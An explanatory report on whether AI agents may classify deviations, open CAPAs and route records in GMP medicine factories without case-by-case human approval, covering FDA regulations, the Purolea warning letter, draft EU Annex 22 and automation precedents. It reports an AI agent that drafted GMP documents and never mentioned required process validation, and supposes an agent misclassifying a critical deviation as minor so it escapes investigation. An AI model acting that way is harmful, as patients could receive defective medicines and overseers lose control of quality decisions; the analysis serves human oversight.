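# AI agents acting without human approval in regulated manufacturing: the conditions and the evidence

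## What does it mean for an AI agent to act alone in a regulated factory?

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legally backed rules for making medicines consistently and to the required quality. The rules cover buildings, equipment, training, testing and records, and specify who may make each decision in a factory, from accepting raw material to letting a finished batch leave the warehouse. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using software tools. Writers in the trade press now discuss which of these factory decisions an agent might make, and whether a person would have to approve each one.

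GMP puts so much weight on decisions and records because defects in a medicine are hard to detect. *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, a public explainer from the US medicines regulator, FDA, says that a consumer usually cannot tell by smell, touch or sight whether a medicine is safe or will work. Testing solves only part of this problem, because a tablet used for testing cannot go to a patient. A manufacturer may test 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand were defective, the batch would contain 2,000 defective tablets, yet a random sample of 100 would include none of them about nine times in ten (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). The manufacturer therefore also has to know how its staff and machines made the batch, and it relies on records that people write, check and sign. These records are a large part of what protects patients, so an agent that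 works on them can affect patient safety.

### One batch, from production to release

A hypothetical plant that sells in both the United States and the European Union makes a batch of two million tablets. The US rules that apply are in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

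Before a plant makes its first tablet, one person prepares and signs a master production record, and a second person checks it independently. The record is the recipe, with its components, weights, instructions and expected yield. The quality unit, which has the authority to approve or reject materials, records, procedures and products, approves the production procedures. The plant also validates the process. Validation means producing documented evidence that a process or system does what it is intended to do, for example, that the mixer spreads the active ingredient evenly through the powder.

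For each batch, staff then copy the master record and fill in the copy as they work. This batch record lists dates, equipment, weights, test results and the names of the people who performed and checked each significant step. Raw materials wait in quarantine until the quality unit releases them. When an operator weighs out the active ingredient, a second person examines the container. During production, staff test samples for properties such as tablet weight and how fast the tablets dissolve.

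Suppose the dryer's air temperature stays above its limit for twenty minutes. This is a deviation, a recorded departure from an approved procedure or an expected result. US rules require the company to record and justify any departure from its written production procedures, but GMP-Verlag's *What is a deviation?*, a note from a publisher of GMP reference works, says that the term has no universal definition and that each company must define it for itself. Deviation counts from different companies may therefore not be comparable.

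Someone has to decide how serious the dryer fault is. WHO's *Deviation Handling and Quality Risk Management* (2013), a non-binding guidance note for vaccine makers, starts with two questions: could the event affect the product or the process, and does it contradict an approved procedure or specification? If the answer to both is no, the event is an incident, and staff simply log it. Deviations proper fall into three classes:

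- A minor deviation affects no quality attribute, critical process parameter or critical piece of equipment. One example is an inaccurate balance used to check the gross weight of incoming materials.
- A major deviation does affect one of these, but harm to patients is unlikely. WHO's examples include sterility tests by inadequately trained staff.
- A critical deviation makes harm to patients highly probable, as when a plant uses an expired or rejected active ingredient.

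Applying these classes takes judgement. The definitions assign the wide range between "unlikely" and "highly probable" to neither class. One of WHO's examples of a major deviation is an out-of-range reading on a parameter that the company had defined as non-critical, which a strict reader of the definitions would call minor. WHO accepts that a company may classify any of WHO's examples differently if the company can justify it. A minor deviation can also become major if it recurs often enough, so nobody can reliably classify the dryer fault without searching the old records for earlier dryer faults.

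For a minor deviation, WHO suggests describing it, correcting it, concluding whether the correction worked, and recording it in a database. A major or critical deviation also requires a root-cause investigation, corrective action and, where applicable, a decision about the batch. A correction is the immediate fix, such as bringing the dryer back into range. Quality assurance staff should approve it beforehand if possible. If it cannot wait, an authorised and qualified person may approve it and carry it out, and quality assurance staff then approve it as soon as they can. Some actions therefore already take effect before the quality department has seen them, though a qualified person has approved them.

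Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) addresses the cause of a problem to stop it recurring. FDA's edition of ICH Q10, an international guideline on pharmaceutical quality systems, distinguishes corrective action, which prevents a recurrence, from preventive action, which prevents a first occurrence. WHO wants quality assurance to approve corrective actions before anyone implements them, and wants documented proof afterwards that they worked. It also acknowledges that investigators often won't find a clear root cause.

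The tablets stay in quarantine while the laboratory confirms the identity and strength of each active ingredient and the quality unit reviews the complete batch record. If the reviewers find an unexplained discrepancy, the company must investigate it thoroughly and extend the investigation to any other batches the same problem may have affected. The next step is batch disposition, the decision to release or reject the batch.

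In the EU, a named individual called the Qualified Person must certify each batch before release. The European Commission's *Certification by a Qualified Person and Batch Release* (2015) lists three matters that the Qualified Person must see to personally, including entering the certification in a register. It lists 21 more that the Qualified Person may delegate to trained staff or third parties, including whether investigations concerning the batch have gone far enough. The Qualified Person therefore relies heavily on other people's work, and should have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. The Qualified Person can still certify a batch after an unexpected deviation if the tablets meet their registered specifications and a risk assessment finds that the dryer fault had a negligible effect.

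### Control programs, chatbots and agents

The program that runs a dryer lowers the heat when the sensor reading rises and raises it when the reading falls. An engineer wrote that rule in advance. The same readings produce the same response, so a tester can check the program across the range of readings the dryer will meet. A chatbot is far less predictable, but it produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. In *Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority*, Drapeau (2026) describes this sequence as prompt, output, review, with an obvious point where a person can stop a bad answer from entering the regulated process.

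An agent combines some of the chatbot's open-endedness with some of the control program's ability to change things. Drapeau compares two systems that a company's inventory might list under the same name, "AI supporting deviation investigations". The first drafts an investigation report from information a person gives it. The second fetches the deviation on its own, searches earlier investigations, selects those that look related, develops possible causes, drafts the report, recommends a classification and sends the record to the next step.

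Some definitions of an agent are broader than others. According to Drapeau, the FDA described agentic AI in December 2025 as systems designed to achieve goals through planning, reasoning and multi-step actions. In *Accelerating Decision Velocity*, Langer and Vuolo (2026) count any program that pursues a defined goal, operates autonomously within a set scope and works together with the rest of the operation, and their examples even include agents for scales and scanners. Much ordinary factory automation would meet that definition. Agents in the narrower sense choose their own steps, which makes them difficult to approve because nobody can write out the sequence beforehand for a reviewer.

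### Where the person stands

People usually describe human oversight of such systems in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. For example, the agent fills in a CAPA form, but the CAPA does not open until someone approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The agent opens the CAPA and sends tasks to colleagues, and a quality engineer watching the list can cancel it. With the human out of the loop, the agent acts and nobody can stop it, although someone may find the result in a later review. The value of having a human on the loop depends on whether that person can intervene in time. An hour-old CAPA is easy to cancel, but a monitor who notices a wrongly released batch after the lorry has left can only start a recall.

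Regulatory usage is looser than these definitions. ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, a note from a European GMP training and information body, explains how a draft EU annex on AI uses the phrase. When a model informs an operator's decision, the company should monitor that operator's training and consistent performance, as it would for any manual process. Whether someone must also review every output depends on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company has tested the model.

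Drapeau objects that "in the loop" means only that a person is somewhere in the workflow and doesn't specify what that person still controls. He proposes sorting an agent's work by six decision rights.

| Decision right | What the agent does | Factory action |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Retrieves or monitors information | Pulls the deviations linked to one set of equipment |
| Interpret | Gives the information a meaning | Identifies a possible recurring failure |
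| Recommend | Proposes an action | Suggests opening a CAPA |
| Decide | Selects an outcome | Classifies an event against set categories |
| Execute | Changes the state of a regulated workflow | Opens the CAPA and assigns the tasks |
| Approve | Makes a GMP determination for which someone is accountable | Approves the closure of a record or the disposition of a batch |

The right in the last row is the one that would bring an agent into conflict with the quality unit's legal authority. A company can grant some of these rights and withhold others, regardless of what the software can do. Drapeau calls the set of actions that an agent may take without further authorisation its "authority envelope".

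The rows of the table overlap more than they appear to, as one of Drapeau's examples shows. An agent that searches ten years of deviation records and returns five relevant cases is judging relevance as well as observing. If it leaves out a sixth case that mattered most, every fact in its report may be correct, yet a competent reviewer can assess all five cases and never learn that the sixth exists. It therefore seems wrong to treat the top of the table as the safe end.

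Drapeau compares two workflows. In the first, somebody observes, a human decides and the AI executes. In the second, the AI observes, interprets, decides and executes, and then a human approves. If the dryer fault went through the first workflow, an investigator would read the temperature trace, look up earlier dryer faults, classify the deviation as major and tell the agent to open a CAPA. In the second, the agent would choose which earlier faults were relevant, classify the deviation as minor and send it down the shorter route before a reviewer received the completed record to sign.

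Both companies could tell an inspector that a human is in the loop. On the strict definition, that would be true of the classification only at the first company. At the second, the assigned class had already determined the record's route before anyone approved it, and only the final signature waited for a person. But if the investigator at the first company got the list of earlier dryer faults from the agent's search, the agent made part of the choice there too.

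### A deviation agent at the invented plant

The invented plant records 1,500 deviations a year, or about six per working day. Two per cent of them, or 30 a year, are critical. The plant is considering an agent that would retrieve similar past cases for each new deviation, classify the deviation, open a CAPA where one is needed, and route the record to whoever handles it next. In Drapeau's terms, retrieving cases is observing with some interpreting, classifying is deciding, and opening the CAPA and routing the record are executing. People would still close the records and decide what happens to the batches.

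A manufacturer might want an agent to act alone in order to speed up decisions. Langer and Vuolo argue that slow decisions now hold back digital transformation in medicines manufacturing more than a lack of data does, and that deviation triage and batch release are among the slowest. Staff have to find data scattered over several systems, build a rationale that will stand up to an inspector, and get approval across departments. Langer and Vuolo report no measured delays. They advise companies to measure their own cycle times first, which seems right.

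Of those three sources of delay, only the last shrinks when a company removes the human approver. An agent could find the data and draft the rationale while a person still approved every result. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain depends on letting the agent act alone, because that depends on how the lost time divides among the three. Drapeau would reply that the economic value of agents comes from delegation, and that if people still perform every retrieval, interpretation and decision, there is little agency left to pay for. That is true, but a company can delegate much of that work and still keep human approval.

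Langer and Vuolo would let an agent draft, classify, recommend, route and "execute within limits", but would forbid it to make final disposition decisions or change validated process parameters. They also want humans to be accountable for every decision relevant to quality. That requirement is hard to reconcile with letting an agent classify deviations, the second of our agent's tasks, because classifying a deviation looks very much like such a decision.

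If an operator at the invented plant uses an expired active ingredient and the agent classifies the event as minor, then under WHO's scheme the event gets no root-cause investigation and no separate decision about the batch. The quality unit still reviews the batch record before release and may catch the error, but the "minor" label suggests to reviewers that there is little to find. If they miss it, patients may receive tablets with too little active ingredient and have no way of noticing. The risk is greater for some products. WHO's critical deviations include missing sterilisation records for materials that touch a sterile product, and its definition of "critical" extends to life-threatening situations.

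The agent can also cause harm by rating events as too serious. If it called hundreds of trivial events critical, investigators would spend weeks on them while sound batches that patients need waited in quarantine. FDA usually advises people to keep taking a medicine even when its maker has broken GMP rules, because interrupting treatment could seriously harm their health.

The invented plant must then decide which of the agent's four steps may take effect before a person approves them. A step takes effect when other people or systems begin to act on it. Retrieval takes effect when the agent's list becomes the evidence for later work, classification when the class determines the route, opening a CAPA when colleagues start on its tasks, and routing when the record reaches the desk the agent chose. The plant could decide differently for each step, and differently for the 30 critical deviations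 than for the other 1,470. It could let the agent handle the ordinary cases and have a person approve the critical ones, but if the agent does the classifying, it also determines which cases that person sees.

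## What do current rules permit?

The invented plant cannot settle that question alone, because inspectors from both of its markets can ask who made each quality decision and on what authority. Neither the US regulations for medicines factories nor their EU counterparts mention AI agents. According to *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), a webinar notice from the law firm Arnold & Porter, this omission does not prohibit AI, and the existing rules are flexible enough for it if a company justifies and governs it like any other control. That is true, but a rule from 1978 can still exclude an agent from a decision by assigning that decision to a person.

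The relevant documents differ in legal force. Statutes and regulations bind the company. In the United States, a medicine is legally "adulterated" if its maker broke GMP rules, even if nothing is wrong with the medicine itself. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law, and a company may take a different approach if it can justify it. Draft guidance is only a proposal. Nearly everything medicines regulators have said about generative AI or agents in factories is in guidance, drafts, letters or speeches.

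### What US regulations ask of people and machines

A binding regulation, section 211.22 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 211.22), gives the quality unit the responsibility and authority to approve or reject components, containers, packaging, labelling and finished products, and the authority to review production records for errors. Under paragraph (c), the unit is also responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a product's identity, strength, quality or purity.

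That section does not explicitly require the unit to consist of people. FDA defines it as any person or organisational element that the firm designates. But the drafters plainly had people in mind, and a neighbouring section requires staff to have the education, training and experience for their jobs.

The regulations give the quality unit authority over many matters without specifying that it must approve each instance separately. An operator who cleans a mixer, for example, follows a procedure that the unit approved once and does not need approval for each cleaning. A company might argue that its quality unit could likewise approve a procedure under which an agent classifies deviations. This argument does not apply to batch release, because the regulations require the quality unit to review and approve each batch's production records before the batch is released.

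eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* is a binding rule that allows a manufacturer to use automatic equipment, including computers, that "will perform a function satisfactorily". The manufacturer must routinely calibrate, inspect or check the equipment under a written programme and keep the records. Under paragraph (b), which the reference site LegalFix reproduces, the degree and frequency of checks on a computer's inputs and outputs depend on the system's complexity and reliability. An agent is complex and its reliability is unknown at first, so the paragraph implies frequent checks. A company that demonstrated its agent's reliability would have a basis in the regulation for checking fewer outputs.

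US rules normally require one person to perform certain operations and another to check them, for example when staff add a weighed ingredient to a batch or calculate the yield. Under paragraph (c) of FindLaw's *§ 21.211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, automated equipment can replace one of the two people if the other checks that the equipment did the job properly.

### The Purolea letter

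FDA applied the quality unit's duties to AI agents in its warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*. Purolea made homeopathic drug products in Livonia, Michigan, including some sold for shingles and genital herpes. In October 2025, an investigator saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas of the factory. The firm had released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed the batch records before release.

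The firm told the investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. It had used AI to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records. The firm had also distributed products without validating the process that made them. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known validation was required, because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

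FDA said the firm had violated 211.22(c) by not reviewing the AI-generated documents to make sure that they were accurate and complied with GMP. This is an ordinary application of the rule, since paragraph (c) covers procedures and specifications regardless of who or what drafts them. FDA also said that if the firm resumed production and used AI for GMP activities, "any output or recommendations from an AI agent must be reviewed and cleared" by an authorised human representative of the quality unit.

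This second demand is much wider, because a deviation agent's classifications are outputs too. How far it applies beyond Purolea is uncertain, because a warning letter is addressed to one firm and creates no rule for others. Purolea had also failed at almost everything, so FDA did not have to consider a well-tested agent in a competent factory. James Boiani, a lawyer quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, calls it "a traditional action where AI is heavily involved". He thinks the cause was unusual, because the firm had replaced people with software and removed critical thinking from the process.

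The letter also leaves practical gaps. FDA did not specify whether the human must clear an output before it takes effect or may do so afterwards. It did not define "output", so a company cannot tell whether the term covers only the agent's final classification or also the list of past cases the agent retrieved while reaching it. FDA also did not explain how thorough the review must be.

Michael Davis, then acting director of FDA's drug centre, later said that an expert human from the quality unit must review and clear any AI output or recommendation "before it can be acted upon". National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) repeats his words from the trade publication Inside Health Policy. He was describing a human in the loop in the strict sense, for every output. RAPS (2026), a society of regulatory professionals, reported that Davis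 became the centre's permanent head on 8 September 2026. His statement still isn't law, and FDA's procedural rules treat such remarks as an official's best judgement at the time, which does not bind the agency.

Current rules do not settle how much human review is required. The National Law Review article suggests that requiring less review for tools with higher validated reliability might encourage companies to build better tools. Until the requirement is clear, quality staff have little reason to review less, because they could be blamed for any errors they miss.

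"Any output" is hard to reconcile with 211.68(b), which lets the frequency of checks depend on reliability. One way to do so is to separate checking from authorising. Nobody needs to check every sum that a validated program computes, but the quality unit must approve every specification, however reliable its author. On this reading, our agent's legal position depends on whether classifying a deviation is more like computing a sum or approving a specification. It seems closer to approving a specification if the class determines whether anyone investigates the root cause.

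Another FDA official had earlier used language that left more room for agents to act without approval. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing* on a January talk by Tina Kiang, who directs the agency's division of regulations and guidance for pharmaceutical quality. Kiang said that AI is "still software" and makes no decisions for anybody, and that the quality unit controls how a company uses AI and its output. A quality unit could control an agent by approving its procedure and monitoring its results, without clearing each item. But Kiang's description fits a model that gives an engineer a number better than it fits an agent that opens a CAPA. Once colleagues have begun work on that CAPA, a decision has taken effect, and the only person who made a decision is whoever set up the agent.

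In the United States, the cautious course for the invented plant is to have a person review each of the four steps before it takes effect. The argument for less review relies on the text of two regulations written before such agents existed, and the head of the drug centre has publicly taken the stricter view.

### A method for deciding how far to trust a model

FDA has also proposed a way to judge whether a model is good enough for a particular job. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page on the agency's work in this field, lists the proposal, which FDA issued as draft guidance in January 2025. The draft speaks of "credibility", meaning trust in a model's output for a stated use, and sets out seven steps. Applied to the classification task at the invented plant, they would look like this:

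1. Define the question of interest. Here it is whether a new deviation is minor, major or critical.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's exact role. The plant would state which records the agent reads, and whether its class takes effect at once or goes to an investigator as one piece of evidence among several.
3. Assess the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.
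4. Draw up a plan to establish credibility, with tests in proportion to that risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use. If it isn't, the company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test more rigorously, add controls, change the model or give up that use.

The third step treats human review differently from the Purolea letter. If an investigator independently classifies each deviation and then compares results, the agent has little influence and the model risk is low. If the agent's classification takes effect on its own, its influence is greatest and the company needs stronger evidence. Human review therefore reduces the evidence needed, but the method does not require it in every case.

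The plant could not rely on this method for permission. The draft covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality. That includes some uses in manufacturing, but the daily sorting of deviations is mostly internal to the company. Kiang still told manufacturers to weigh model risk, the consequence of the decision and the model's influence on it before they integrate a model into a process, which extends the draft's reasoning beyond its formal scope.

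The document also has little legal weight because it was still a draft in August 2026, and even final guidance would not be legally binding. Guidance more specific to manufacturing may follow. In *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies*, Eglovitch (2026) reported in February that the drug centre planned to issue guidance that year on quality considerations for AI and machine learning in manufacturing. The centre noted that it is not obliged to follow its list of planned guidance.

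### The European draft on artificial intelligence

EU legislation sets the binding duties for medicines manufacturing, and a collection of guidelines called EudraLex Volume 4 interprets them, as IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, accurately describes. Inspectors use the guidelines as their working standard, so a company that doesn't follow them has to show that its own method is as good. In July 2025 regulators proposed adding Annex 22, a guideline on artificial intelligence, to the collection. A working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international scheme through which medicines inspectorates align their standards.

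PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows models that learned from data only if they are static (they do not keep learning during use) and deterministic (identical inputs always produce identical outputs). Models that fail either condition "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft explicitly applies the same exclusion to generative AI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current agents. Companies may use these for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for ensuring that the outputs are suitable.

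The draft gives the models it permits more freedom than the Purolea letter gives agents. It describes tasks that a model may "assist or automate", such as accepting or rejecting products. Review of every output may be needed only where a human operator makes the decision and the company has tested the model less. A well-tested static model could apparently work without such review, provided it performed at least as well as the process it replaced.

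Suppose the invented plant trained a small deterministic classifier on its own past deviations and then froze it. If the classifier passed its tests, the European draft would let it sort new deviations without a person approving each one. The draft would not allow a language model to do the same job, even if a person approved every result, because it permits language models with human review only in non-critical uses. In the United States, by contrast, Davis's statement would permit the language model with a reviewer and forbid any AI agent without one.

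Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft does not use the word "agent". It instead classifies agents by properties it does define. An agent built on a language model is generative, and one that may handle the same task differently from run to run is probabilistic. The draft would rule out the deviation agent for critical work on both grounds.

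### Should the type of model decide?

The case for exclusion starts from the purpose of validation, which is to establish how a system will behave in future use. Testing serves that purpose only if the system in use is sufficiently like the one the company tested. According to Drapeau, random variation is only part of the difficulty with generative models. Four of the draft's own controls also require things that a user of such a model may be unable to provide.

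The draft calls for test cases that were not used in training, but a company that licenses a language model usually cannot inspect its training data. The draft also calls for a record of which features led to each classification. A language model can write a plausible account of its reasoning, but that account may not describe how the model reached its answer. A third control is the confidence score, which lets a system mark a doubtful case as "undecided". A language model assigns probabilities to words, so a false but fluent statement can score highly. Finally, the draft calls for the company to control every change to the model, but a vendor may update a hosted model on its own schedule.

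Some of these objections are stronger than others. The invented plant's past deviations are confidential, so an outside developer is unlikely to have trained on them, although it may well have trained on WHO's published examples. The plant could also avoid unannounced updates by running a fixed version on its own servers. Both problems depend largely on how a company obtains and tests the model. The problems with explanations and confidence are harder to avoid, and they matter most for an agent that acts alone, because it would have to recognise which cases to hand to a person.

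Determinism also does not guarantee safety, because a deterministic model that misclassifies a certain fault will misclassify it the same way every time. Drapeau adds that medicines makers already validate biological assays whose results vary, and rely on people who may give different answers on different days. They control this variation with defined limits, monitoring and training. In his view, a company needs to be able to characterise and bound the variation well enough for the intended use.

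In its formal comments on the draft, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025), an industry association, asked regulators to allow dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications where companies have rigorously evaluated them and justified their use on the basis of risk. It objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical because ICH Q9, the international guideline on quality risk management, treats risk as a matter of degree. As an alternative, it pointed to another international document that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality.

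ISPE's best point is that the draft never defines "direct impact". Classifying a deviation might count as direct because the class determines whether anyone investigates, or as indirect because the quality unit still reviews the batch record before release. Two careful companies could therefore disagree about whether the draft covers this use.

ISPE's proposals for measuring generative models are less convincing. One is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a model assigns to a classification and the actual result, counted as 1 if the classification is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the agent assigns a 90% probability to a deviation being minor, the gap contributes (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the deviation is minor and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it isn't. The score would penalise the confident falsehoods that worry Drapeau, provided that the plant knew the correct class. ISPE's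 other suggestions include relevance and coherence, which measure whether an answer is on topic and logically consistent, but an answer that gives the wrong root cause can score well on both.

ISPE also wanted to keep the principle of separating test data but cut much of the draft's detail on how to do it, which it said could be very difficult to apply. Instead of review of every output, it described a human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which automated monitoring alerts experts when a model crosses a set threshold. ISPE's broader argument that the restriction would hold back innovation may be correct, but it gives no reason to think that the excluded models are safe enough. Its comments show that the draft's boundary is awkwardly drawn, but they contain no results from a generative model in a critical application.

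### Reconsideration in Europe

The consultation ran until 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026), the agency's notes of a meeting with industry on 4 February. There, industry associations again asked to be allowed to use generative AI in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they had no position yet on the points raised and expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year.

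By May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, had said that the drafters would have to decide whether the text could move away from distinguishing between deterministic and probabilistic models (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, Bioprocess Online, 2026). If it did, it would focus on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how a company could reduce the risks. Cuddy did not predict what the drafters would decide.

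EMA then held an expert workshop, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed session for the drafting group the next day. EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions. Many concern guardrails, which are controls around a model that block, correct or flag bad output. EMA asked how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain fabricated data and incorrect recommendations, what should happen when they fail, and what evidence would justify relying on them. It also asked what form of human oversight a company would still need with guardrails in place, and whether some critical decisions would remain unsuitable for generative AI under any combination of guardrails and oversight.

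The last question suggests that EMA was considering a boundary based on the decision as well as the model. The answers it heard in the open session came mainly from industry groups. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to speakers from EFPIA (which represents drug companies), PDA (a society for pharmaceutical manufacturing) and ISPE (another association). EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, and had asked the speakers to report where experts disagreed.

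In August Drapeau wrote that EMA still expected a report from the workshop, and that the inspectors' work plan called for a final text to reach the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the annex as a consultation draft, so its exclusion of generative models is not in force. But the draft is the only detailed European text on the subject, and a plant that built a critical process around a language model now would be relying on the final version to permit it.

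In January 2026, EMA and FDA jointly published ten general principles for the use of AI in drug development. EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* reproduces them from FDA's announcement. They include a clear context of use, a risk-based approach, data governance and management of a system throughout its life. Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, a Polish legal news article, confirms that they also cover production and are not binding. Under the first principle, "human-centric by design", developers should respect ethical values. The principle does not address whether a person must approve an agent's output, the point on which the two agencies' published statements differ most.

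### The Qualified Person's duty

An agent cannot certify a batch in the EU, whatever happens to Annex 22. Directive 2001/83/EC, binding legislation that each member state carries into national law, requires a manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. That person must normally have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a similar subject, and have at least two years of practical experience. The Qualified Person is responsible for ensuring that the manufacturer made and checked each batch in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation, and must certify this in a register. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who is facing disciplinary proceedings.

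No software could meet these conditions, however accurate. Parliament and the member states would have to amend the directive to change that, whereas the Commission can revise a guideline such as Annex 22 without new legislation.

Annex 16, the Commission's guideline on batch release, lets the Qualified Person delegate most of the checks, but only to trained staff and third parties. An agent is neither, though staff may use one as a tool. If the deviation agent at the invented plant classified an event as minor and nobody looked further, the Qualified Person would still be responsible for the batch, and would want to know how the plant had checked that the agent's classifications were correct.

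### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

Medical device makers work under different rules. A new US quality regulation for devices took effect in February 2026, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2026). It incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, which makes the standard's requirements binding. Under the standard, a manufacturer must validate any process whose results it cannot or does not verify afterwards. Sterilisation is the usual example, because testing whether a sealed device is sterile means opening it. The manufacturer must also validate the software it uses in production and in its quality system, with effort in proportion to the risk.

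FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, finalised in September 2025, describes a way to do this. The manufacturer determines what the software is for and whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety. It tests high-risk functions more rigorously than the rest and records the result. The guidance is not binding, and it does not call for a person to approve every output. Davis's statement came from the drug centre and concerned medicines, so a device maker may have more room to let an agent act, although ISO 13485 requires it to record which person authorises the release of each product.

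The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is binding but probably has little effect on the deviation agent. Its definition of an AI system, which draft Annex 22 also uses, is broad enough to include such an agent, but most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in products covered by listed EU safety laws, such as some medical devices, and AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safe operation of electricity and water supplies. Neither group includes quality decisions in a medicines factory, and chemical processing as such is not a listed use. Factory AI could still be high-risk if it served as a safety component of a regulated product.

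Even for high-risk systems, the Act generally requires that people can oversee the system effectively, including by overriding or stopping it. A human on the loop can meet this requirement. The Act requires separate human confirmation of results only in special cases, mainly when a system remotely identifies people by their faces or other bodily features.

The invented plant should still take care with the agent's fourth step, routing. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate workers. If the agent sent each record to whichever investigator covered that equipment, there would be little risk of it being classed as high-risk. If the agent learned which investigators closed records fastest and sent them the urgent cases, it might count as a high-risk system under employment provisions unfamiliar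 to the plant's quality department.

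## Where do machines already act without case-by-case approval?

Machines in medicine factories already adjust tablet presses, send suspect tablets to waste and supply data that replace laboratory tests, without anyone approving each action first. Regulators accepted these uses on specific evidence, in one case as early as 1985. A manufacturer that wants its deviation agent to act alone is likely to cite them as precedents.

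### Tablet lines that correct themselves

In continuous manufacturing, powder enters one end of a line while finished tablets leave the other. The first product made this way was approved in 2015, according to Wahlich (2021) in *Continuous Manufacturing of Small Molecule Solid Oral Dosage Forms*. The product was Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis medicine, according to *Continuous Formulation Approaches of Amorphous Solid Dispersions*.

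Such a line can correct the process and reject material by itself. *Impact of Vertical Blender Unit Parameters on Subsequent Process Parameters* describes a line that does both. Sensors measure how much powder is waiting above the tablet press, and the press speeds up when the level rises and slows down when it falls. This is closed-loop control, in which a measurement changes the machine's settings without human action. A near-infrared probe also scans the powder, and a statistical model estimates from the spectrum how much active ingredient it contains. If the estimate goes outside its limits, the line can divert the affected tablets to waste. It starts collecting tablets again a set time after the estimate is back within limits.

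The limits come from studies of how the line behaves. EMA's *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2023) gives an example in which a feeder briefly delivers 20% too much active ingredient. The blender dilutes the surge, so the powder stays within 90–110% of the labelled strength if the surge lasts less than 90 seconds. The example sets the acceptance limit at 80 seconds to leave a 10-second margin. A 40-second surge triggers no diversion or investigation, because the developers had already worked out its effect. If the surge lasts 300 seconds, the automation system controls when the line starts and stops diverting material, and staff investigate the cause if needed.

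Q13's third case is a series of 40-second surges, each acceptable on its own, that together spoil the powder. In a simple model (not part of Q13) that treats the blender as one well-stirred tank, a 20% surge lasting t seconds raises the strength by 20 × (1 − 2^(−t/90)) percentage points, which reaches the 10-point limit at 90 seconds. A single 40-second surge adds about 5 points. If such surges alternate with 40 seconds of normal feeding, the fourth pushes the powder past 110%, because the blender has not yet cleared the earlier ones. Recurring minor deviations pose the same problem for a deviation agent. The tablet line handles it more easily because its probe measures the accumulated result rather than each surge separately.

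Before a company may rely on this, it must establish how long material spends in each part of the line, for example by adding a tracer and timing its exit. It must also validate any model against criteria fixed in advance and keep checking it during production. The application for approval must state what triggers a diversion, how the company chose the amount to divert, and when collection resumes.

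People still decide what happens to the batch. If surges recur, they assess the diverted material and the whole batch after the investigation. An unnecessary diversion by the line wastes tablets. The line could affect patients only by continuing to collect tablets it should divert, because bad tablets would then stay in the batch and later checks may not find them.

### Process data in place of a laboratory test

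Real-time release testing relies on process data to release a batch. EMA's *Guideline on Real Time Release Testing (formerly Guideline on Parametric Release)* (2012) gives an example in which a company could calculate the drug content of tablets from their weight, the evenness of the blend, and the purity and particle size of the active ingredient. The system then determines whether the batch meets its specification for drug content, and no laboratory routinely tests the finished tablets for it. The batch certificate reads "Complies if tested".

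The authority must approve the real-time testing method beforehand, for specified sites, and can withdraw approval based on an inspection or other information. If the real-time results fail or are heading towards failure, the company must investigate. It may not use a laboratory test of the finished tablets instead, because it could then choose whichever result favoured release. If an instrument breaks down, a contingency plan may allow the laboratory test temporarily.

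To get approval, the company must show that the method is "equivalent to or better than the end product test". Where applicable, it runs both methods in parallel at commercial scale and compares the results. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018), a GMP guideline on the same subject, adds that measurements taken during production should accurately predict the finished product's properties.

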